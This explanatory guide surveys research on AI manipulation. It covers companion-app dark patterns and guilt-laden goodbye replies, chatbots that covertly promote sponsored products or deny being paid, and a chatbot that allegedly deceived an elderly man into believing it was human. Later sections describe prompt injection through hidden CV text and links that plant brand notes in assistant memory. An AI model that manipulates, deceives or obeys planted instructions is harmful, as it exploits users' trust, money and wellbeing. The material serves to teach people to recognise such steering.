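A dark pattern is a design choice that leads users to do something they did not intend, to the provider's benefit. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) looked for dark patterns in five popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 they followed a script in each app, from opening an account to buying and cancelling a subscription, and recorded 276 dark patterns. The total depends on the researchers' judgement and on how many screens an app has, so the examples are more useful than the count.

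The apps presented their characters as having feelings and a life of their own. Many characters claimed a bond with the tester almost from the first messages. Replika keeps a "diary" of what its character supposedly did and thought while the user was away, and some entries seemed designed to get the user to reveal more about herself.

Paradot told a tester that it was creating memories, then asked for an upgrade when she tried to read them. Replika placed the character behind its subscription screens, and the character responded warmly when the user bought things for it. All five apps sold virtual money, which makes it harder for users to see how much they have spent. A petition for an investigation of Replika describes a more direct case, in which the app sent a user blurred "romantic selfies". When the user couldn't open them, the chatbot replied, "Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro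 version together."

Other features bring users back. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual money for opening the app each day and had relationship levels that unlocked new features. Linky sent large numbers of unprompted messages, and testers could not always tell whether a person or an AI character had written them.

The petition appears in Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit organisation. They collected dark patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other technology, and kept 37 that could apply to chatbots. They sorted these into five groups:

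- exploiting data and memory
- misleading users about facts or about the chatbot itself
- keeping users engaged at the expense of their autonomy
- creating a false social and emotional connection
- pressing or tricking users into spending money

General-purpose chatbots also use some of these patterns. When the researchers told Meta AI that they had a secret and asked it to promise silence, it answered, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul." The chatbot cannot guarantee this, because company staff may read chats for moderation, research or product development. ChatGPT shows a pop-up suggesting a break after long use, but its "keep chatting" button is large and black, while the option to stop is small text reading "This was helpful".

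The list is a good guide to what to look for, but it doesn't show how common each pattern is. Joshi and colleagues warn that companies might time advertisements to users' moments of distress and that a chatbot might demand payment to preserve a user's memories, but they had no evidence of the first and had not seen the second. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, ChatGPT offered to help interpret a laboratory report and advised the user to leave out her name and ID number. The researchers label this "Safety Blackmail", but many patients would consider it helpful.

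Automated tests face the same difficulty. *DarkBench* (2025) is a set of prompts for detecting dark patterns in language models' replies. Its creators acknowledge that their views may have influenced which patterns they chose, how they defined them and how they wrote the prompts. A score also measures only a model's propensity to use these patterns, so it cannot show whether users stay longer, pay more or confide more as a result.

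### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Pressure after a goodbye is easier to test for than most of these patterns, because the user has just said she wants to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers independently judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative.

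The rate of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, with an average of 37.4% across these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It focuses on wellbeing, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. One app is not enough to establish which of these features explains the result, but it does show that a companion chatbot can let users leave without manipulating them.

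The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes, then sent a goodbye message. Jessie answered either neutrally or with one of five tactics taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100.

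| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
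| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | The chatbot grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |

Another tactic, ignoring the goodbye, appeared in 3% of the manipulative replies in the apps. The percentages total more than 100%, apparently because one reply could use several tactics. In the second experiment, the neutral reply was "Okay. That's all for now."

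All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral reply did. De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement rose by "up to 14×", but the baseline was very low, at about one message for every four people who received a neutral goodbye. Measured in time, the strongest tactic kept people about 82 seconds longer.

That tactic, promising one more thing, worked mainly by making participants curious, rather than by making them expect to enjoy the conversation more. In a further experiment, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't require a long relationship. Guilt did not explain any of the effects, perhaps because participants had only just met Jessie.

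Many people kept writing while trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% the participant repeated that they wanted to go. About 43% answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot. Others complained or corrected it, and because those messages also count as engagement, a company that looks only at message counts could assume that irritated users are satisfied.

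The risk to the company depends on the tactic. People who read the needy or restraining replies were much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply, which held people longest, increased neither intention, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. However, these people were reacting to an imaginary app, and nobody measured whether real users cancelled.

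The experiments also told participants when to say goodbye, so most had no reason of their own to leave. On three real services, between 12% and 23% of conversations included a goodbye, and many people presumably just close the app. But goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and in some groups of the longest, more than half included one. The most involved users may therefore face pressure at parting most often.

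### Whether companionship helps or harms

In earlier work by De Freitas and others, conversations with an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises similar evidence of short-term relief, especially for isolated people, but also cites studies in which heavy, dependent use displaced human contact and worsened loneliness.

Surveys tend to find that people who use chatbots socially are worse off. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which combined a survey with chat histories donated by users, linked such use to lower wellbeing, particularly among people who used chatbots intensively or revealed a lot about themselves. These findings don't show that chatbots made people unhappy, because lonely people may be more likely to start using them.

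An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely. A companion app attracts 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others, and changes nobody's loneliness. It then has 140 users, of whom 60, or 43%, are lonely. Among the 860 non-users, 140, or 16%, are lonely. A survey would find loneliness more than twice as common among users, only because lonely people were more likely to start using the app.

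*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed the same Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. This is stronger evidence than a single survey because it helps to show whether the companionship or the lower wellbeing came first. Still, a divorce or a move to a new city could lead someone to see fewer people, feel worse and talk more to a chatbot at the same time.

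Random assignment removes this problem. The largest experiment of this kind comes from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. To vary its warmth, they found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, then added or subtracted different amounts of it to create five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or politics, with a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations.

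In the first session, participants rated the warm versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They never rated the warm versions as clearly more helpful. A company that collects ratings after single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people value warmth in the long run.

Participants who talked to warm versions became more attached, however. They felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points on average. The sadness grew over the month, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Moderate warmth produced more attachment than extreme warmth, and the researchers estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that moderate level.

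For 23% of participants, attachment to the chatbot grew while their liking for it declined, which Kirk and colleagues see as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that a warm version produces one additional case for every 23 people compared with a cold one. They put the figure at one for every 11 when comparing people who discuss personal matters with a warm version to people who discuss politics with a cold one. They identified these cases from trends in people's ratings over four weeks, not by diagnosis.

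After a month, the warmth of the AI had almost no effect on emotional health, and the confidence interval leaves room for only a very small difference in either direction. Social health, which covers loneliness and contact with others, did not clearly change either. The warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. Memory had little effect on most outcomes, including wellbeing.

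People who discussed personal matters with the chatbot ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. This may be because the political conversations helped, since people in a separate study who talked to the chatbot only once did about as well as those who discussed personal matters. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so this comparison is only suggestive.

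These results count against the claim that a month of moderate use harms the average adult, and against advertisements' promises of better mental health. They don't show what happens to someone who talks to a companion for hours a day, or who was already unwell. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots, suggests that the same system can intensify whatever emotional state a user is already in. If so, an average effect near zero could hide benefits to some users and harm to others.

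### Deaths linked to chatbots

The most serious allegations concern minors and vulnerable adults. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to Joshi and colleagues, they allege that ChatGPT, in its final exchange with him, presented his suicidal thoughts as legitimate and something to be proud of. Rauh and colleagues mention a Character.AI chatbot that allegedly played a key role in a 14-year-old boy's suicide.

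In the third case, according to press reports cited by Joshi and colleagues, a Meta AI chatbot repeatedly assured a 76-year-old man that he was talking to a real woman and invited him to "her apartment", giving an address. The exchange reportedly ended in his death. If the account is accurate, the chatbot plainly deceived him, whether or not the company is legally responsible.

These accounts are not court findings, and as with the reports of delusions, a transcript alone cannot show that the chatbot caused the harm. Teachers who use these cases should describe the claims as allegations and check each lawsuit's status before the lesson, because cases can settle, fail or go to trial within months.

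### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, operators must clearly tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

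The rules on suicide and self-harm in California's SB-243 apply to users of all ages. Operators must have procedures to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, direct users to crisis helplines and publish those procedures, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Annual reports on how often operators refer users to crisis services begin on 1 July 2027, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*.

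An earlier draft of the law would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law omits that duty, so it does little about a chatbot that begs an adult to stay.

China's rules address attachment more directly. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They impose duties concerning emotional dependency, addiction and the protection of minors, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Article 13 requires providers to identify risks to users promptly and take emergency measures. Article 19 requires them to offer a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration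 of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

A writer for Just Security argues that the United States should follow China in treating emotional dependency as a risk at every age. But giving users a convenient exit may not be enough. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, manipulative replies kept people talking even though a prominent "End Conversation" button appeared right after the chatbot's reply.

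### Warning signs, and one goodbye

A chatbot that claims to suffer when users are away holds them responsible for suffering they have no reason to believe is real. A request for money deserves particular suspicion when it comes at an intimate moment, such as an offer to unlock a memory or a blurred picture for a fee. A promise of secrecy is also suspect, because the company may still store and read what users write. Daily rewards and "I miss you" notifications are milder signs of pressure, and some users enjoy them.

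Other signs appear in the user's own life. She may turn down invitations so she can spend time with the chatbot, hide what she spends, or keep opening the app although she no longer enjoys it. These may reflect loneliness as much as manipulation, but they are good reasons to talk to someone she trusts. If she is thinking about suicide, she needs human help from a crisis line or emergency services.

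To check whether the chatbot pressures her to stay, she can say goodbye once, in plain words such as "I'm going to log off now", and read the reply. "Good night, talk to you soon" accepts her decision. If the chatbot instead reproaches her, asks a new question, brings up a secret or describes blocking the door, she should close the app without explaining or apologising, since a second goodbye gives it another chance to keep her talking.

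A reply that resists a goodbye is more informative than one that accepts it. An app that pressured users at the 31% rate measured for Replika would still accept about two in three goodbyes without pressure, and the chance of it accepting three in a row would be about one in three. Users can note the replies over several evenings when they are leaving anyway.

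## Recognising hidden steering in recommendations, suggested text and summaries

An assistant can steer people less openly than a companion chatbot that pleads with a departing user. It chooses which options to list, what order to put them in and how fully to describe each one. Every useful recommendation involves these choices, because shoppers don't want to read about every washing machine on sale. These choices become manipulation when they serve an aim that the user cannot see.

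### One purchase, from question to order

Suppose a user's washing machine breaks down, and she asks a shop's AI assistant for "a quiet, reliable machine for under £500". The shop stocks 400 machines and earns a higher commission on one brand.

| Step | What the assistant does | How the commission could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting | Turns "quiet" and "reliable" into search terms | "Reliable" becomes "best-selling", which favours the brand with the most advertising |
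| Searching | Retrieves 20 machines from the catalogue | The search covers only brands that pay commission |
| Shortlisting | Keeps five of the 20 | A cheaper machine with a better repair record drops out |
| Ordering | Puts one machine first | The high-commission machine takes the top place |
| Describing | Writes a few lines about each machine | One gets a warm paragraph, and a rival gets "basic, and some buyers mention vibration" |
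| Closing | Offers a next step | "Shall I order it for tomorrow?" refers only to the first machine |

The user sees only the results of the last three steps. If the best machine for her never reached the shortlist, she can't find this out by reading about the other five, however carefully. Checking facts won't help much either, since every sentence in the answer may be true.

An odd list of recommendations doesn't prove a hidden motive. A model may favour a brand that sells well without being told to, because more reviews and pages are written about it.

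### The sponsored-book experiment

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which shares two authors with the debate study described earlier, measured how far an assistant can redirect shoppers. In January and February 2026, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. Some used an ordinary search page. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five recent models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b.

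Participants did not know that the system randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Each time a model searched the catalogue, it received the five titles closest to the request, one of which was sponsored. On the search page, two of every ten results were sponsored.

Marking books as sponsored at random avoids a problem with sales data from real shops. Publishers may pay to promote the books they expect to be popular, so if promoted books sell well, the promotion may have worked, or the books may have been more attractive to begin with. When the sponsored books are picked at random, they are on average as attractive as the rest, and someone who ignores the promotion will choose one about 20% of the time. A rate clearly above 20% must therefore come from the promotion.

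| Form of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

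When the chatbot had open instructions to persuade, about 20 of every 100 people who talked to it would have chosen a sponsored book anyway. It redirected about 41 of the other 80, or about 21 when it also had to conceal its aim. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot was instructed to persuade. Results did not clearly differ among the five models.

The chatbot's rate was nearly three times the search page's, but the search page was a weak baseline. Putting sponsored books at the top did not detectably raise their share above 20%, so the gap would be smaller in a shop whose promoted results work better.

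The "Sponsored" label on each promoted book had surprisingly little effect. Participants who saw the labels had also read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, yet more than half still chose a promoted one. The drop of 5.7 percentage points could be due to chance, but the published standard errors are also compatible with a real reduction of up to about 12 points. The comparison is a little weaker because Salvi and colleagues tested the labels two weeks after the version without them, on a new group of people. In some conversations, the model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

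Participants first said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who had then named the books they thought the system favoured. The detection score is the average share of named books that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed nothing. When the chatbot concealed its aim, 14.6% of people reported bias, and the books they named were sponsored 68% of the time. Most of the others had suspected nothing, so they never looked for a favoured book.

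Finally, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. When the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups whose chatbot tried to persuade them. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two people in three preferred the dollar, so many of them cannot have cared much which book they chose. People who don't care are probably easier to steer, so the results may not apply to more important choices, such as a washing machine or, especially, a pension.

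### How the models undersold the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues also compared the models' descriptions of sponsored books and other books. With open instructions to persuade, superlatives and emotional language appeared 96 percentage points more often in the sponsored descriptions, which were also 67 words longer. The models more often gave the other books caveats and warnings (a gap of 55 points) or a flat, perfunctory description (42 points). They rarely made things up (a gap of 3 points).

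The two ways of playing down the alternatives were the strongest predictors that someone would choose a sponsored book. Fitting the description to the reader's tastes came third. Praise did not predict the choice, probably because the models praised almost every sponsored book, leaving few conversations without praise for comparison. The models picked these techniques during the conversations, so the techniques may not have caused the choices. For example, a reader who was already wavering might lead the model to add more caveats about the other books, and might also be easier to persuade.

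When told to conceal their aim, the models nearly stopped giving the other books flat descriptions, and the gap fell from 42 points to 8. They kept many of the caveats, for which the gap was 38 points, perhaps because a caveat looks like honest advice.

### Advertisements woven into answers

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) put advertisements into replies to all kinds of requests, not only those about shopping. Their system identified the topic of a conversation, built a profile of the user's age, interests and personality, and randomly picked one of ten products on that topic. The model then had to work the product smoothly into its reply. When the researchers ran the system on 1,000 real ChatGPT requests, 433 of the replies contained the product.

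In the experiment, 179 Americans spent about half an hour using the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. They believed they were assessing its personality. One group saw no advertisements, another saw unlabelled ones, and a third saw them with a small blue "Sponsored" link below the reply. Within each group, some participants used GPT-4o and others used the older GPT-3.5.

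Between 67% and 88% of the people who received advertisements noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook links to advertisers' websites for references. This may explain why people rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than without any. But each combination of model and advertising had only about 30 participants, so the difference in ratings is uncertain.

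About half of those who could have seen the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and no more than four clicked on it. Roughly 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising instead. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Another found a plug for the design service Canva in a cover letter for a teaching job, so anyone who sent the letter would have been advertising Canva to an employer under their own name.

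Tang and colleagues placed a product in every reply where it was remotely relevant, which came to about eight times per conversation. Occasional advertisements would probably be less irritating and harder to spot.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave each of 233 people three invented problems, either financial, such as what to buy, or emotional, such as how to handle a conflict. Every problem had one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial problems, the harmful options were products that did not exist, were more than the buyer needed, or made the buyer dependent on them. In the emotional problems, they were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

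Participants rated the options, talked to one of three AI agents and rated the options again. The first agent tried to help, the second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a list of established psychological tactics.

| Change after the conversation | Helpful agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
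| Financial: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper reports two of these figures inconsistently. For the financial problems, its abstract gives 35.8% for the helpful agent and 62.3% for the agent with the hidden aim, which would reduce the gap from 33 points to about 27. The emotional figures are consistent throughout.

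Adding tactics did not lead more people to a harmful option, much as extra manipulative cues added little success in the DeepMind experiments, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial problems, 13% of people mentioned signs of a hidden motive in their feedback when the agent had only an aim, compared with 29% when it also had tactics. Sabour and colleagues never asked directly about hidden motives, so more people may have been suspicious. Even so, at least three-quarters of participants in every group called their agent helpful.

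Nobody stood to lose money or a friend, and people may take more care over a real decision. The harmful options also seem not to have been obviously bad, since more than a quarter of people with a financial problem moved to one after talking to the helpful agent.

### Advertising in chatbots as of October 2026

These three studies show what models can do when researchers instruct them to promote a product or hide an aim. The results are not evidence that any company conceals paid promotion in its chatbot's answers.

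Open advertising is now common in ChatGPT. OpenAI began testing it in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, the company was extending it to a total of 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to The Standard's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Tang and colleagues reported in 2024 that two other chatbots, Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe, used people's chat histories to personalise advertisements. Companies can change their advertising policies within months, so teachers should check each provider's current help page before a lesson.

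According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements appear only on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI says it does not show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to someone under 18, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Users on the Free plan can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages and fewer tools.

Advertisements in ChatGPT appear below the answer with a label. OpenAI is also testing a format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. The system selects advertisements using the topic and intent of the conversation, the advertisement's text and the advertiser's targeting choices. With personalisation on, it can also use past chats, stored memories and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. With personalisation off, it still uses the current conversation. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but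 not users' chats.

In its original February announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that when several advertisements fit, it would show the most relevant one first. The help page now lists advertisers' bids alongside relevance as factors in the order.

OpenAI says that "Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers." According to the company, advertisements run on separate systems, advertisers cannot shape or rank responses, and the model cannot see an advertisement unless the user shares it. If so, ChatGPT differs from the systems in the book experiment and the experiment by Tang and colleagues, where the same model gave the advice and did the selling. But we have only the company's word for this. Outsiders could test the claim by asking the same shopping questions many times on Free accounts with advertisements switched on and off, then comparing the brands in the answers.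 Even if the claim is true, an answer can still favour a brand because of the model's training or the web pages it reads.

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of a newer format, Sponsored Agents, which lets someone who clicks on an advertisement start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. These agents are clearly labelled and kept separate from ChatGPT's answers and the original chat, and only selected American advertisers can use them so far, according to CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads*. The user chooses to talk to a seller, as she would in a shop, so this is more open than advice from an assistant she believes to be neutral. The book experiment still gives some reason to doubt that a label will protect her once the conversation starts.

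### How suggested text can change the writer's opinion

Many email programs and word processors now suggest how a sentence might continue. Suppose a user is writing to her city council about a proposed charge for driving into the centre. She types "I think the charge", and the program suggests "will give our children cleaner air" in grey. She can accept the suggestion with one key or ignore it, but either way she has read an argument for one side while trying to think of her own.

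In an early test, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one answer. Their texts, and the opinions they gave in a later survey, leaned towards that answer.

A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, including four of the five researchers from the 2023 study, has since run two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes them and interviews Williams-Ceci in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some received suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long and favouring the tests. Others read a list of the same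 arguments before writing, and a control group had no help.

On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group. That would be about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, although results on the two kinds of scale are not strictly comparable. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information alone doesn't explain the shift. About 30% of those who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions moved too.

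In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions now came from GPT-4 and leaned left or right depending on the topic. People who saw them moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's position, while the control group did not.

In this experiment, telling participants that the suggestions were biased did not reduce the shift, whether they learned it before writing or immediately afterwards. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. Most people who saw the biased suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them.

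Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. The user writing to the council might adjust her opinion to match her letter, because it is uncomfortable to have signed something she doesn't believe. She might infer her opinion from what she wrote, as people sometimes decide they must have been hungry when they see how much they ate. Or the suggestions might make arguments for one side come to mind more easily. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. The last one fits *Reactive Writers* (2026), which found that people writing with AI stopped retrieving ideas from memory and instead evaluated and developed what the AI offered. The user may then miss objections she would have thought of by herself.

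The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing, so nobody knows whether the change lasts or grows with daily use. They also biased the suggestions on purpose, whereas ordinary writing tools may be less biased, or biased in different directions on different subjects. Because the two teams overlap so much, it would be valuable for other researchers to confirm the findings.

### Slanted summaries and search answers

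A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose that of 40 people who reviewed a washing machine, 30 praised how quiet it is and 10 reported a leak within a year. One summary reads "Buyers love how quiet it is, though a few mention problems." Another reads "Quiet, but one reviewer in four reports a leak in the first year." Someone who reads only the first could buy the machine without knowing how common the leaks are.

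The book experiment is recent evidence that such differences matter, because a book description is a kind of summary. When the chatbot put sponsored books first but kept the catalogue's descriptions, 26.8% of people chose one. When it could describe the books in its own words and argue for them, 61.2% did. These figures don't isolate the effect of the descriptions, since the chatbot could also persuade people in the rest of the conversation. But flat descriptions of the alternatives were among the best predictors of its success.

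In experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) found that biased ordering of election-related search results shifted undecided voters' preferences by 39.0%. In *The Answer Bot Effect*, Epstein et al. (2022) found that the boxes above search results that answer a question directly shifted preferences by up to 38.6%, and that a single spoken answer from a simulated Alexa assistant shifted them by more than 40%.

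Such percentages are easy to misread. If a shift of 39% means 39% more supporters than before, a candidate with 50 supporters among 100 people would gain about 20, not 39, which is still a large change. Participants in the 2022 experiments had only just read about two candidates for prime minister of Australia, so they knew little that could help them resist a slanted answer. People who follow an election closely would probably shift less.

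Both studies predate the AI summaries that now appear above search results, so their figures may not apply to those summaries. One 2022 finding, though, was that people spent less time searching and clicked on fewer results when an answer box appeared. If AI summaries have the same effect, fewer readers will open the pages that could show them what a summary left out. A summary can also be slanted without anyone intending it. Williams-Ceci points to other research showing that text from language models can be politically biased.

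### Signs of steering, and four checks

Unequal treatment is the clearest sign of steering. For example, one option may get a long, warm description while the others get a line each, or every option except the favoured one may come with a warning. Another sign is a brand name in a text that didn't need one, such as a cover letter. But a smooth, balanced-looking answer is weak evidence of neutrality, because the chatbots that hid their steering in the book experiment seemed balanced to most people.

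None of the studies described here tested the following checks. They are worth doing when buying a £500 machine or writing to the council, but probably not when buying a toothbrush.

**Users can state their criteria before asking.** The user writes down what she needs, such as a price below £500, a noise limit and a two-year guarantee. She then asks for a table of those facts for every machine on the list. The table makes it harder for the system to hide an alternative behind a vague description, and she can see if the top recommendation fails one of her criteria. Writing the criteria first also keeps her from adopting the recommended machine's features as her criteria.

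**She can ask what was left out**, for example, "Which machines meet these criteria but aren't on your list, and why?" The reply may be steered too, so she should use it as a source of names to look up. Asking the chatbot whether anyone has paid it is less useful because the answer may be false, like the denial the participant received.

**Users can compare a recommendation with one from a source that is funded differently.** A consumer organisation funded by its members' subscriptions has less reason than a shop, or a review site that earns commission, to favour a brand. A second chatbot helps only if its provider's income comes from a different source. Even then, both chatbots may draw on the same web pages, including pages that sellers wrote to influence them.

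**Users can write down their own view before accepting suggested text.** Before switching on the suggestions, the user writes two or three sentences about what she thinks of the driving charge and why. This may not protect her, because participants in Williams-Ceci's second experiment had stated their opinions in a survey weeks earlier and their opinions still shifted. Writing down reasons just before starting the letter may work better. At the end, she compares the letter with her first sentences. If her position has changed and she can't name the argument that changed it, she can go back to what she wrote first.

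## Checking for planted content and AI-run scams

A shop or a chatbot company can steer its own assistant. Outsiders can also influence it, without access to the model or its system prompt, by planting instructions or false claims in pages it will read. Scammers also use their own chatbots to write to targets while posing as a friend, a partner or a bank.

### Why a model may obey a text it should only read

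Prompt injection is text planted in a page, file or message that an AI assistant reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate adds a hidden instruction to his CV, telling the model to approve him. The recruiter doesn't see it, but the model reads it and may follow it.

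Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database carried them out. Programmers solved this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this solution isn't available for language models because they receive instructions and outside material as a single text.

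The markers and training described earlier make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C thinks nobody may ever be able to rule one out. Filters that look for suspicious phrases are weak because an attacker can endlessly reword the same instruction. David C warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

### How one summary can leave a brand in memory

Suppose a user is reading about travel insurance on an insurer's website. Under the headline is a button labelled "Summarise with AI".

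1. She clicks the button, which is a link to the assistant she normally uses. The link also carries a message written by the insurer, and the assistant receives it as though she had typed it.
2. The message asks for a summary of the article. It then asks the assistant to remember the insurer as a trusted source on insurance.
3. The assistant writes a good summary. It also saves the note, just as it would save a note that she is vegetarian.
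4. Two months later, she asks which policy would suit her father, who has a heart condition. The service adds the saved note to the conversation, and the assistant recommends that insurer first.

By then she has forgotten the article, and nothing in the answer connects it to the button. Starting a new conversation won't help, because the assistant's memory carries over. She may even think the recommendation is more independent than an advertisement, since she chose the assistant herself and its provider earns nothing from the insurer.

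Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several messages concerned health or financial services, and the most aggressive ones were meant to store whole paragraphs of sales copy. Website owners can add such a button with a ready-made plug-in, which its makers advertise as a way to get AI systems to cite a site more often.

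These figures count attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the note or whether anyone bought anything as a result. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. Its most striking story, in which a finance director commits millions to a supplier that had planted a note in his assistant's memory, is hypothetical. Microsoft also sells an assistant and security software, so it has some commercial interest in the subject. But the count covers only links in email, so it leaves out the same buttons on ordinary web pages.

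### When the assistant can browse, send or buy

The damage that planted text can do depends on what the assistant is able to do.

| What the assistant can do | What a planted instruction could achieve |
|---|---|
| Only answer | Slant one summary or recommendation |
| Remember | Slant later answers in other conversations |
| Browse while the user is logged in | Open her accounts and copy what is there |
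| Send messages | Pass on private information, or write to her contacts in her name |
| Buy | Order from a shop that the attacker chose |

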